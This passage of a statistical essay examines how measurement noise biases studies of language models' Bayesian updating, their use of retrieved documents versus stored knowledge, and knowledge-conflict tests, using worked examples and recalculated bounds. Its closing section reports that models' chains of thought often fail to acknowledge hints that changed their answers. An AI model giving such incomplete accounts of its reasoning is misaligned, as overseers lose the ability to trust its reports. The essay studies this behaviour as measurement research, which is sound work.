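expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

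Each P is the probability of a string of words given the text before it. Models process text in short pieces called tokens, and the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The researchers read these probabilities directly, so sampling adds no randomness.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the test material in ten categories, including novelists. Each category has at least five possible answers, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations. Within a category, every combination of two answers, one piece of evidence and one opening is a case, which gives 6,460 cases per model. The cases overlap heavily because five answers form ten pairs.

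Imran and colleagues tested models from five families that had completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text. The largest had about 15 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The main measure was the correlation between expected and observed updates. They also considered the average squared gap between the two, but a model that gave every token the same probability would score perfectly on that measure without responding to anything.

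Every model had a positive correlation, and larger models generally had higher ones. The two updates pointed in the same direction in 64 to 76 per cent of cases, but the slopes were all well below 1, from 0.30 to 0.48. Imran and colleagues say the reason is unclear and leave it to future research.

### How much of the shortfall noise could explain

The published figures put a limit on how much of this shortfall noise could cause. Let W be the expected update and Y the observed one. As before, W = X + U, where X is the true strength of the evidence and U is noise, and Y = bX + e, where e now includes any noise in the measured answer. If U and e are unrelated to X and to each other, attenuation makes the ordinary slope, cov(W, Y)/var(W), too low.

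Now run the regression the other way and predict W from Y. The slope is cov(W, Y)/var(Y), which is also too low, because the noise in Y is now in the predictor. To express this line in the original terms, as the change in Y for each unit of W, take the reciprocal:

var(Y) / cov(W, Y) = (b² × var(X) + var(e)) / (b × var(X)) = b + var(e) / (b × var(X))

For a positive b, this is never below b, so the true slope lies between the two estimates. The upper estimate equals the fitted slope divided by the squared correlation, which is cov(W, Y)² / (var(W) × var(Y)). In the earlier worked example, the fitted slope was 0.6 and the correlation was 0.67, so the bounds are 0.6 and 1.33, and the true slope of 1 lies between them.

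The table applies this to Imran and colleagues' published results. The last column is a new calculation that is not in their paper.

| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Correlation | Fitted slope (lower bound) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 1.54 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 0.93 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 1.33 |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 0.85 |
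| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 0.84 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 0.87 |

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the true slope is between about 0.46 and 0.84, so noise in the expected updates could account for much of its shortfall from 1, but not all of it. For noise alone to cut the slope from 1 to 0.46, it would have to make up 54 per cent of the variance in the expected updates. The correlation between expected and observed updates could then be no higher than 0.68, but it was 0.74. The range for the smallest GPT-2 is 0.35 to 1.54, so that model might underweight evidence, weight it correctly or overweight it. The smallest Pythia is the only other model whose range includes 1.

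Sampling error is unlikely to change the result for the Llama model. Even if the overlapping cases carried only as much information as 600 independent ones, the 95 per cent interval for its correlation would be roughly 0.70 to 0.77, still above 0.68.

The bounds also weaken a comparison between larger and smaller models. Imran and colleagues observe that larger models mostly have slopes closer to 1. But in the Llama family, the bounds on the slope are 0.38 and 0.88 for the smaller model and 0.46 and 0.84 for the larger. The two models could give evidence the same weight, and the larger model's probabilities could simply be less noisy.

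### Errors that both updates share

Since the same model supplies both updates, their errors may well be related. For example, "Jane Austen" and "irony" often appear together in print, which could raise the probability of each string after the other by more than the evidence justifies. An error like this adds to both updates and usually makes the model look more responsive than it is. If the shared error is large enough that b × cov(U, e) exceeds var(e), the true slope can also lie above the upper bound.

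Given the published figures, the 8-billion-parameter Llama could be a perfect updater only if at least 63 per cent of the variance in its expected updates were error, and if that error had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the error in its observed updates. Such shared error is possible, since both sets of updates come from the same associations between words, but it is a much stronger assumption than ordinary noise.

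A slope of 1 may also be the wrong standard. Imran and colleagues measure the probability of the remark after the author's name, and the probability of the name after the remark. Bayes' theorem connects the two only if Austen and Shakespeare accompany the remark in the same proportions whichever sentence comes first. In real writing, the proportions may depend on the order, because someone who has named a favourite author may then give details specific to that author, while someone who starts with a general remark could be leading up to almost anyone. A model that predicted text perfectly might therefore have a slope other than 1.

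Imran and colleagues suggest that the low probability of the evidence phrases may have lowered the slope. The phrases were much less probable than the answers, and the slope was lower for the less probable phrases. This could reflect a real weakness in how models handle unusual evidence, but noise could produce the same pattern. Phrases in the novelist category range from two words ("subtle irony") to nearly forty, while the researchers asked for answers of at most three tokens. A long phrase has a low probability because it is the product of many token probabilities, and each token adds another chance for incidental wording to affect the expected update.

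The bounds hold even if some phrases are noisier than others, so uneven noise can't explain the whole shortfall in the larger models, but exaggerated expected updates could. If every expected update were twice the true strength of the evidence, a perfect updater would have a slope of 0.5, and the correlation would not change.

Language models can exaggerate when asked how strong a piece of evidence is. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking a model for the log-likelihood ratio in a single question produced "inflated, frequently wrong-signed weights", and that scoring the evidence separately under each hypothesis worked better. If a researcher used single-question answers as a proxy, and they were always twice the true size and had the wrong sign a fifth of the time, a perfect updater would have a slope of only 0.3 instead of 1. Imran and colleagues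 read token probabilities rather than asking for a number, so their expected updates may not have this fault.

A change in the measured slope over time is also hard to interpret. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses the same correlation and slope to study models in repeated games. Llama 3.1 70B's slope started at about 1 and later fell below 1, and the paper concludes that updating gets worse over long interactions. But if the evidence varied less in strength in later rounds, the same amount of noise would flatten the slope more, even if the model hadn't changed.

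Some tests instead measure whether a model's prior belief predicts the direction of its next update. A rational observer's prior shouldn't, because an observer who can foresee a change of mind should already have made it. The slope of updates on priors is called the Martingale score. A positive slope means the model is entrenched in its views, and a negative slope means it overreacts to new data. Noise in the measured prior enters both sides of this regression with opposite signs, since the update is the new belief minus the prior. If the true priors have a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 2, a rational model would score −0.4 and seem to overreact.

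*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) identifies an errors-in-variables bias in the original score and corrects for it. The study tests models that choose laboratory experiments, and it uses another language model to infer their beliefs from their written reasoning, which is probably a noisy measure. The study still finds no entrenchment after correcting for this noise, which could have hidden it.

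### Tests with a known correct answer

Several recent studies use tasks like the one with poker chips, where the researcher can calculate the correct belief exactly. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked each time for a prediction of the next flip. All the models' predictions generally moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to 50 per cent and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100.

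The evidence in these tests contains no noise, so noise in the evidence can't explain either result. Random variation in the answers might explain part of the first. Samanta and colleagues average probabilities across trials, and random variation in log-odds pulls such an average towards the middle, as it did for the person who slipped one step. It would pull the larger models' averages towards the middle too, so those models probably overreact more than the averages suggest.

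Some smaller models gave visibly different predictions when they saw the whole sequence of flips in one prompt instead of one flip per turn. A researcher who used only one format could mistake an effect of the format for a general failure to use evidence.

An exact answer is a fair standard only if the model has the information used to calculate it. In another test by Samanta and colleagues, models infer what type of user produced a series of film ratings. The exact calculation uses the full distribution of ratings for each type of user, but the prompt gives only the averages. The researchers therefore treat the exact result as an upper limit and expect even a good model to fall somewhat short of it.

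Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, put all the necessary figures in the prompt. Two sources each issue three reports about a yes/no fact, and each report is right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt also describes how strongly reports from the same source depend on each other. With even prior odds and six independent reports that all say yes, the correct probability is 98 per cent. Counting each source only once gives 78 per cent.

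One test compared models' ordinary answers with their answers after an instruction to count each source once. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases. The instruction raised their mean squared distance from the correct probability by 0.044, almost exactly the error of the counting rule itself. Their ordinary answers must therefore have typically been within about two percentage points of the correct probability. GPT-6 Luna's ordinary answers were less accurate, and the instruction moved them closer to the correct probability.

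These results show that a low slope in one test isn't a general property of language models. Imran and colleagues may still be right about the models they tested, which were much smaller and had less training.

Shao and colleagues measure distance from the exact answer, and noise affects a distance differently from a slope. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also measures a distance, between a model's full set of probabilities and the correct ones, after fixing the prior from outside. Random error in the stated probabilities usually increases such a distance, which makes the model look less accurate. But a large distance alone doesn't show whether the model updated too little or too much.

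Another option is to look for inconsistencies that don't depend on how strong the evidence is. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) has models judge criminal cases. The order of independent pieces of evidence should not affect the final probability of guilt. The models came close to Bayesian updating overall, but strong evidence followed by weak evidence led to a sharp drop in the probability of conviction, even when the prompt told them to follow Bayes' theorem. Noise in ratings of the evidence could not cause this drop, because the comparison doesn't use ratings.

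### Opposing advice and the ratio of updates

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, report a large overreaction to advice. A model chooses between two possible latitudes for a city and is then given another model's supposed answer and stated accuracy, which ranges from 50 to 100 per cent. The adviser is fictional, so the researchers control both. They measure the first model's confidence in its original choice before and after the advice.

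Each trial's ratio is the observed change in confidence divided by the change that Bayes' theorem requires. When the model couldn't see its earlier answer, the ratio for Google's Gemma 3 12B was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. The ratios were 3.40 and 1.26 for Gemma 3 27B, and 2.44 and 1.08 for GPT-4o. A model that is 75 per cent confident should drop to 56 per cent when an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy disagrees. If it moved 2.58 times as far, it would drop to 27 per cent.

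Noise in the expected update biases the average ratio of observed to expected updates upward and the regression slope downward. Suppose a model correctly updates by 1 in each of two trials, but the researcher calculates expected updates of 0.5 and 1.5. The ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33, so the model seems to overreact. Regressing observed on expected updates through the origin gives a slope of 0.8, so it seems to underreact. Dividing the average observed update by the average expected update gives the correct value, 1.

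Here the stated accuracy is exact, but the expected update also depends on the model's initial confidence, which the researchers have to measure. They used token probabilities, adjusted so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. An error in initial confidence affects both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, because the observed update is the final confidence minus the initial confidence.

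Noise in measurements of initial confidence can make a perfect updater seem to overweight opposing advice and underweight supporting advice. For example, a model's true initial confidence might be 75 per cent, but the researcher measures it at 90 per cent half the time and 60 per cent the other half. If an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees with the model, the ratios of observed to ideal change in confidence are 3.19 and 0.18, which average 1.68. If the adviser agrees, the ratios are −0.46 and 1.55, which average 0.54. These 15-point errors are larger than Gemma 3 12B's average calibration error of 9 points, but smaller errors have the same kind of effect.

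The limits of the probability scale add to the contrast. When the model starts at 75 per cent, supporting advice from this adviser should raise its confidence by 12.5 points and can raise it by at most 25, so the ratio of actual to warranted change can't exceed 2. Opposing advice should lower it by 19 points and can lower it by up to 75, so the ratio can reach 4.

Very small expected updates can also dominate the average ratio of actual to expected updates. If a model is 99.9 per cent confident and an adviser with 60 per cent accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall by only 0.05 percentage points. If it falls by one point, the ratio is 20. When the adviser is right only half the time, the correct update is zero and the ratio is undefined.

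The overreaction is not just an artefact of the ratio. Kumaran and colleagues also report the average difference between the model's final confidence and the correct confidence. For Gemma 3 12B, this difference was −30 points after opposing advice when the model's own answer was hidden, and close to zero when the adviser's answer was hidden too. Errors as large as those in the example above would produce a difference of only about −3 points.

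The case is weaker for GPT-4o. Its final confidence was 31 points too low after opposing advice, but it was also 15 points too low after no advice. About half of its apparent overreaction may therefore be unrelated to the opposing advice. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 34 and 8 points.

The most direct evidence of overreaction is how often Gemma 3 12B changed its answer. A rational model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence. With advisers that were 50, 60 and 70 per cent accurate, Gemma 3 12B switched more often than not until its confidence reached 77, 92 and 96 per cent respectively. At 70 per cent confidence, it usually switched even when the adviser was only 50 per cent accurate. Random sampling can't explain that, since a model that leans towards its original answer should repeat it more than half the time.

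## Separating evidence from prior knowledge in context-use tests

A model that answers a question with a document in its prompt can draw on the document or on prior knowledge from training. Several studies conclude that models rely too heavily on prior knowledge. If a researcher estimates both influences together but measures the document's evidence poorly, the analysis will understate the document's influence and attribute some of it to prior knowledge.

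### Two predictors in one regression

Let Y be the model's final log-odds for an answer, X how strongly the document supports that answer, and K the model's prior. Scale X and K so that each has a variance of 1, let r be the correlation between them, and suppose that

Y = bX + cK + e

The researcher measures K exactly but sees only W = X + U in place of X, where U is classical error. If W has reliability L, its variance is 1/L. The covariance of W and Y is b + cr, the covariance of K and Y is br + c, and the covariance of W and K is r, because the noise is unrelated to everything else. The least-squares weights w (for the proxy) and k (for the prior) must then satisfy

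w/L + rk = b + cr

rw + k = br + c

The second equation gives k = br + c − rw. Putting that into the first leaves w(1/L − r²) = b(1 − r²), so

w = bL(1 − r²) / (1 − Lr²)

k = c + br(1 − L) / (1 − Lr²)

Suppose a model relies entirely on the document, so b = 1 and c = 0, and let L and r both be 0.6. The document's estimated weight is 0.384/0.784, or 0.49, and the prior's is 0.24/0.784, or 0.31. The researcher would report that the document has only about one and a half times the weight of stored knowledge, which the model didn't use.

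With the proxy alone in the regression, the slope would have been 0.6. Adding the prior lowers it to 0.49, because the slope then depends only on variation in the proxy that the prior can't predict. The prior predicts 36 per cent of the true variation in the evidence and none of the noise, which leaves 0.64 of true variance and 0.67 of noise, a reliability of 0.49. The prior's coefficient rises by the weight the document loses, 0.51, multiplied by the correlation of 0.6.

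A model that follows Bayes' theorem adds the log-odds from its prior to the log-odds from the document, so both true weights are 1. The table shows the weights a researcher would estimate for this model, again with r = 0.6 and a reliability of 0.6 for any noisy measure.

| What the researcher measures with error | Weight on the document | Weight on the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
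| The document | 0.49 | 1.31 |
| The prior | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A model that weights a document and its stored knowledge equally appears to favour stored knowledge by nearly three to one when only the measure of the document's evidence is noisy. Equal noise in both measures makes both estimated weights too low but leaves their ratio correct.

As with a single predictor, more data doesn't reduce the bias. Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2015), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, simulated an outcome that depended on one variable with a weight of 1 and not at all on a second, correlated one. When noise made up 40 per cent of the variance in the measure of the first variable, the estimated weights were 0.54 for the first variable and 0.21 for the second, with either 100 or 1,000 observations.

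Gillen and colleagues found a likely case of this bias in real data. Earlier research had concluded that men choose competition more often than women, even after controlling for overconfidence and risk attitudes. But risk attitudes are harder to measure than gender, and a single laboratory task measures them badly. When Gillen and colleagues used several measures of risk attitudes and overconfidence, the gender effect was no longer statistically significant.

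The direction of the bias depends on the correlation. If r is zero, the prior's estimated weight is not biased. If r is −0.6, the estimate is 0.31 too low, and a model with a real prior weight of 0.3 would seem not to use its stored knowledge. *Achieving Reliable Causal Inference with Data-Mined Variables* (2020) warns that the direction is hard to anticipate with more predictors or non-classical errors.

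### Why the document is usually the noisy one

Researchers can often measure a model's prior directly. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for improving context use, measures the strength of a model's memory as the probability of its top answer when the model sees only the question. Researchers have no comparably direct measure of how strongly a page of text supports an answer, so they use a relevance label, a similarity score, another model's rating, or a check for whether the text contains the answer.

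In ordinary retrieval, the correlation between the model's prior and the evidence is probably positive. Pages that name Canberra as the capital of Australia are common both in training data and in the collections searched during retrieval, so a model that already favours Canberra will usually receive documents that support it. For an obscure fact, the prior and the retrieved evidence both tend to be weaker.

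The same bias arises in the many studies that sort questions into groups instead of fitting a regression. Suppose a model answers correctly if and only if its document contains enough information, whatever it learned in training. Seventy per cent of the questions it could have answered without a document come with a sufficient one, compared with 30 per cent of the others. The researcher correctly labels whether a document is sufficient 80 per cent of the time.

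| Label on the document | Accuracy on known questions (per cent) | Accuracy on unknown questions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 90 | 63 |
| Insufficient | 37 | 10 |

Mislabelled documents produce the entire 27-point gap between known and unknown questions in each row, because a document labelled sufficient is more likely to actually be sufficient when the question is one the model knows. The gap could easily be mistaken for reliance on memory.

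### Passages that contain the answer without giving it

A passage can contain the words "Andrew Lloyd Webber" without saying who composed *The Phantom of the Opera*, or identify the composer using a different form of his name. For both reasons, *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) rejects labels based on the answer's exact words, although they take little effort to produce, and labels passages by whether they support the answer.

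*Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021) gives an early estimate of how often a passage contains an answer without supporting it. It examined 20 questions for which a search had returned a passage containing the answer among its top three results. In 30 per cent of cases, the passages gave no evidence for the answer. The sample is small, but the search had ranked these passages as highly relevant, so a random passage containing the answer would presumably be less likely to support it.

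Pandey's claim that small models ignore their context relies on this kind of label. Pandey gave models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters an "oracle" passage, which contained the answer string. With this passage, the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly answered only 14.6 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer alone. Pandey concludes that the obstacle is the model's use of context rather than the quality of retrieval.

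The oracle passages came from a collection that covered about 2 per cent of English Wikipedia. It would usually lack the article a question was based on, yet 756 of the 1,000 questions had their answer string in some passage. An ordinary search of the same collection found the answer string in its top 20 results for only about 34 per cent of the questions, so it missed more than half of the 756. Many of these could be chance matches, and Pandey acknowledges that some oracle passages may mention the answer only incidentally.

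In one of Pandey's sample errors, a 3-billion-parameter model was asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* and replied that it could not tell from the context. The study counted this as a failure because the composer's name appeared in the passage, but the reply was correct if the passage didn't connect the name with the musical. Such refusals made up 7 per cent of this model's failures and 24 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's. In another sample error, the 3-billion-parameter model described Jutland as a body of water. That is wrong whatever the passage said, but it doesn't show that the model ignored good evidence unless the passage located Jutland in Denmark.

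Label errors as common as those in the 2021 sample wouldn't fully explain the model's low accuracy. If 70 per cent of the oracle passages were useful and the model never answered correctly from the rest, its accuracy with a useful passage would be 21 per cent. Pandey also estimates that accepting wordy or partial answers would raise the original score to about 21 per cent, and the two corrections together give 30 per cent. Even with this more lenient scoring, accuracy with a useful passage would reach 80 per cent only if about three-quarters of the passages were useless. Pandey tried dropping the lowest-scoring 15 per cent of passages, which changed accuracy by at most one point, but the passage score doesn't separate incidental mentions from useful evidence, so this wouldn't have removed them.

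Pandey's other main result contradicts the idea that the models ignored their passages. When given an oracle passage, Qwen2.5-7B got wrong 42 per cent of the questions it had answered correctly without one. A model that ignored the passage would have kept those answers. The default prompt told models to answer from the context, which could explain some of the losses, but the 3-billion-parameter model did about as badly when the prompt let it fall back on its own knowledge. These results suggest that small models handle added text poorly, a different fault from preferring what they already know.

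### Labelling passages by sufficiency

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, investigated whether errors in retrieval-augmented generation come from the model or from the documents. They call a context sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. The answer need not be correct, so a labeller can apply the definition without knowing the right answer, and a misleading document can count as sufficient. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a context that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

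People used this definition to label 115 deliberately difficult question-context pairs, and judged just over half of the contexts sufficient. The table shows how models from 2024 performed on each group.

| Model | Correct, sufficient context (per cent) | Wrong answer, sufficient context (per cent) | Correct, insufficient context (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 3.2 | 9.6 |
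| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 12.7 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 25.4 | 9.6 |

In the remaining cases the models declined to answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed on 57 of the 115 questions, but only 10 of those failures came with a sufficient context. Without the labels, a researcher might have concluded from the 57 failures that the model made poor use of its documents.

Those 10 still matter, since better retrieval wouldn't have prevented them. In larger tests on three public benchmarks, Joren and colleagues traced some failures with sufficient context to models that had the necessary facts but didn't combine them, for instance on questions requiring arithmetic or several linked steps. In other cases the document's answer differed from the benchmark's answer key, so the model may have been marked wrong for following the document. The researchers could not identify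 the cause in a substantial number of cases.

In the same study, checking whether the context contained the answer string agreed with the human labels of sufficiency 81 per cent of the time. The check missed 24 per cent of the sufficient contexts, and 13 per cent of the contexts it accepted were insufficient. If this check were used to label contexts, and a model's accuracy depended only on whether its context was really sufficient, these errors would shrink the measured accuracy gap between sufficient and insufficient contexts to 62 per cent of its true size. Gemini 1.5 Pro's gap would fall from 75 points to 47.

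For the benchmark tests, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to assign the labels, which matched the human ones 93 per cent of the time. By the same calculation, a gap measured with these labels would be 86 per cent of its true size. Sufficiency labels from a language model are therefore a much better proxy than string matches, but gaps measured with them still need correcting.

String matching can also mark correct answers wrong. Joren and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts. When the model had sufficient context, 49 per cent of its responses contained the expected string, but another language model judged 74 per cent of them correct. String matching had rejected answers such as "Jerry Buss" where the key said "Gerald Hatten Buss". It therefore gave a failure rate of about half, roughly twice the rate based on the other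 model's judgments.

Labelling context as either sufficient or insufficient also hides differences in how strongly it supports an answer. On the three benchmarks, the best models gave correct answers in 35 to 62 per cent of cases with insufficient context. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and some were facts the models already knew. In others, the document supplied part of the necessary information and the model filled in the rest from memory. For example, one question concerned a video game, and the document stated that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse but did not mention the game's link to the Mickey Mouse series. Counting every correct answer given with insufficient context as stored knowledge therefore attributes some of the document's contribution to the model's prior knowledge.

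Some failures still appear when the researcher changes only the text around the evidence. In a test on 200 samples, Xia classified 36 per cent of Qwen2.5-14B's responses as failures to find the evidence when the model had to read the full text, and none when it read a short set of retrieved passages. Mislabelled evidence is unlikely to explain such a large change, because the retrieved passages contained the relevant facts. On HotpotQA, another benchmark of linked questions, failures to find the evidence were rare even with the full text. The retrieved passages sometimes lacked facts the model needed, so a low score on that version could reflect the retrieval as well as the model.

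The choice of search method can also change the conclusion. For one small model tested on Bangladeshi law in Bangla, Mahadi and colleagues report an estimated benefit from context of 0.2 points with keyword search and −3.9 points with search by meaning. They note that using only one search method would have changed how many models seemed to benefit from context.

### Documents from real searches

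Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B on 5,490 pairs of claims and web passages. The claims came from fact-checking sites, and two people judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. Half the passages had no clear stance or didn't contain enough information. Agreement between the judges was 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, and ranged from 0.50 to 0.80 across the sites.

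Their measure of context use compares the probabilities a model gives to "True", "False" and "None" with and without the passage. It expresses each change as a share of the largest change possible, counts it as positive if it goes in the direction implied by the passage's label and negative if not, and averages the three. A model that follows every passage completely scores 1. But if the judges labelled an insufficient passage as supporting, a model that correctly moved all its probability to "None" would score −1/3. If a fifth of the passages labelled as supporting were mislabelled in this way, a perfect model would average 0.73 on passages with that label.

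On older artificial datasets, both models often moved away from passages that refuted a claim, which Hagström and colleagues call context-repulsion. They rarely saw this with real passages, but found that the models used supporting passages less than the artificial datasets had suggested. This difference could be partly due to noisier labels as well as harder text.

They also tested which features of a passage predict whether models use it. Word overlap between claim and passage, a common stand-in for relevance, correlated only weakly with context use on the real data. Relevance may matter little to whether models use a passage, or word overlap may measure relevance badly. The second explanation is plausible because a passage can repeat every word of a claim without giving any evidence about whether the claim is true.

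The source of the passage was a better predictor. Both models were more likely to follow a refuting passage if it came from a fact-checking site. Hagström and colleagues suspect that the source captures something their finer measures miss, such as direct and assertive language. That would fit the two-predictor formula, because a researcher can record a passage's source almost without error, and the analysis can then attribute to the source the effects of qualities that word counts measure only roughly.

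### When the researcher edits the passage

Knowledge-conflict studies seem to avoid this problem. The researcher writes a claim that contradicts what the model learned and assigns it to a question at random. Random assignment makes the evidence unrelated to the prior, so r is zero and the formulas reduce to bL and c. If the passage also means exactly what the researcher intended, L is 1 and both estimated weights are correct.

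Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) come close to this ideal in *Memory vs. Context?*. They gave 31 models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital. They paired each of 218 countries with the capitals of the others, which produced 47,299 prompts in which the false capital was almost unrelated to how well a model knew the country. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30 per cent of the time, and larger models did so more often.

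Even here, evidence labelled "conflicting" varied in ways the label doesn't record. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the one-line statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens, every model became more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points and in one case by 57. Rewording the question could change the share of memorised answers by up to 95 points. Some of the apparent reliance on stored knowledge is therefore a response to a weak statement or a particular phrasing.

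Tests of context use also need to check whether the model knows the answer without the context. Several of the smaller models almost never named a book's real author when the context contradicted it, which could be mistaken for strong reliance on context. But they got none of these questions right even without a conflicting statement, so they had no memorised answer for the context to override.

Swapping a name can also fail to change what a passage says. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), a dataset built by swapping names in passages, counts the original answer as a sign that the model relied on memory. Suppose someone changes "Canberra" to "Perth" in a passage that goes on to describe the national parliament and Lake Burley Griffin. Those details give a reader reason to doubt the edited sentence, and a model that answers "Canberra" may be using them. If a fifth of the edits fail completely, a model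 that always follows the text will appear to rely on memory a fifth of the time.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) uses this weakness to reconcile two well-known findings. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages and found that models kept their trained answers about 47 per cent of the time. In 2024, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a false answer, and models followed them about 96 per cent of the time. The explanation is reasonable, but the two studies also tested different models, and Jeripity Venkata did not compare the two kinds of passage directly. The increase that Fouilhé and colleagues found with coherent passages supports the explanation more directly.

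If edits fail at random, every fact looks equally resistant to change. If they fail more often for well-known facts, the real content of the passage is again correlated with the prior, and the two-predictor problem returns. That could happen if passages about famous subjects contain more names, dates and places that point to the original answer. Suppose 10 per cent of edits fail for obscure facts and 40 per cent for famous ones. A model that always follows its passage will give the original answer 30 percentage points more often for the famous facts, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that strong memories are harder to correct.

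Implausible claims can have a similar effect. Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, drawing each false answer at random from the right general category. One prompt named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul, and another named a man who died in 1954 as the director of *Breaking Bad*. Claims chosen this way vary in credibility, and a model with more knowledge of the subject is more likely to detect an absurd one. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 95 per cent of obscure facts and 72 per cent of famous ones. However, most of the false statements it didn't follow concerned facts it had answered correctly when asked without them, which suggests that knowing the answer played a larger part than implausibility.

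The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are clearer evidence that prior knowledge has a real effect. When the model saw only the false statement, it followed it about 99 per cent of the time for famous facts. When it answered the question first and then saw the same statement, it followed it 72 per cent of the time for famous facts and 95 per cent for obscure ones. Badly chosen false answers can't easily explain the lower rate for famous facts, because the model had accepted the same answers when it saw them alone.

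Jeripity Venkata also entered two measures of the prior in one regression: how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page, and how often editors revise its entry in the database Wikidata. Page views strongly predicted resistance, but revisions did not. The two measures were uncorrelated, so noise in one could not have shifted part of its effect to the other. But revisions to a whole entry are a crude measure of how stable one fact in it is, as Jeripity Venkata acknowledges, and that noise would bias the estimate for revisions towards zero.

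Researchers can check whether an edit to a passage worked before they test a model on it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each false passage contradicts the correct answer, whether it supports the intended wrong answer, and which answer it points to overall. A researcher could drop the passages that fail these checks, or see whether failures are more common for facts the tested model knows well.

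Without such a check, researchers know only what kind of evidence they meant to create. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, used language models to generate conflicting, incomplete and irrelevant versions of the evidence for science, trivia and arithmetic questions. They made the incomplete versions by removing about half of the sentences. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5 was right 8 per cent of the time with no evidence, 95 per cent with all of it and 67 per cent with the incomplete version. The 67 per cent could result from partial use of every shortened text, or from full use of those that still contained the crucial step.

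They also report that models respond inconsistently to conflicting evidence, because average confidence didn't reliably fall. This average measures confidence in whatever answer the model gives, not in its earlier answer. On the arithmetic questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent with conflicting evidence while its confidence rose from 74 to 93 per cent, as one would expect if it had adopted the false reasoning.

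Failed edits and weak passages make a model look more attached to its memory than it is, so they can't explain findings that models follow the context over their memory. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that models could answer correctly without any context and added a context that supported a wrong answer. Although the models were allowed to use their own knowledge, a Qwen model gave the right answer only 8 per cent of the time and a Llama model 12 per cent. If some of the contexts were less misleading than intended, the models' real deference to false text was even greater.

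*Task Matters* (2025), by contrast, reports that models did worse whenever a task involving any knowledge required an answer that contradicted what they had learned. The paper takes this as a sign that they favour their own knowledge. On tasks that called for stored knowledge, the models relied on it more when the passage was less plausible, as they should if they weigh the passage as evidence.

A conflict test that records only whether a model's answer matches its memory or the passage can't measure how much weight the model gave each one. Suppose a model's prior favours its original answer by 6 in log-odds, and the passage should shift the log-odds by 4 towards the alternative. A model that weighs both correctly should still favour its original answer by 2, which is a probability of 88 per cent. The test would then record an answer from memory, the same result it would record if the model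 had never read the passage.

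## Hints and the labelling of which answers they changed

Hint tests also record a model's response as a yes or no, according to whether its answer switches to the hinted option. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switches in which the chain of thought credits the hint. Earlier research that Young cites put this rate at 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

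A switch to the hinted answer is a proxy for use of the hint, because a sampled answer can also change by chance. Suppose a model with no hint answers C 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and A 10 per cent. A researcher asks twice, adding a hint towards B the second time, and the model ignores the hint. The first answer has a 70 per cent chance of not being B and the second has a 30 per cent chance of being B, so the researcher will record such a switch 21 per cent of the time.

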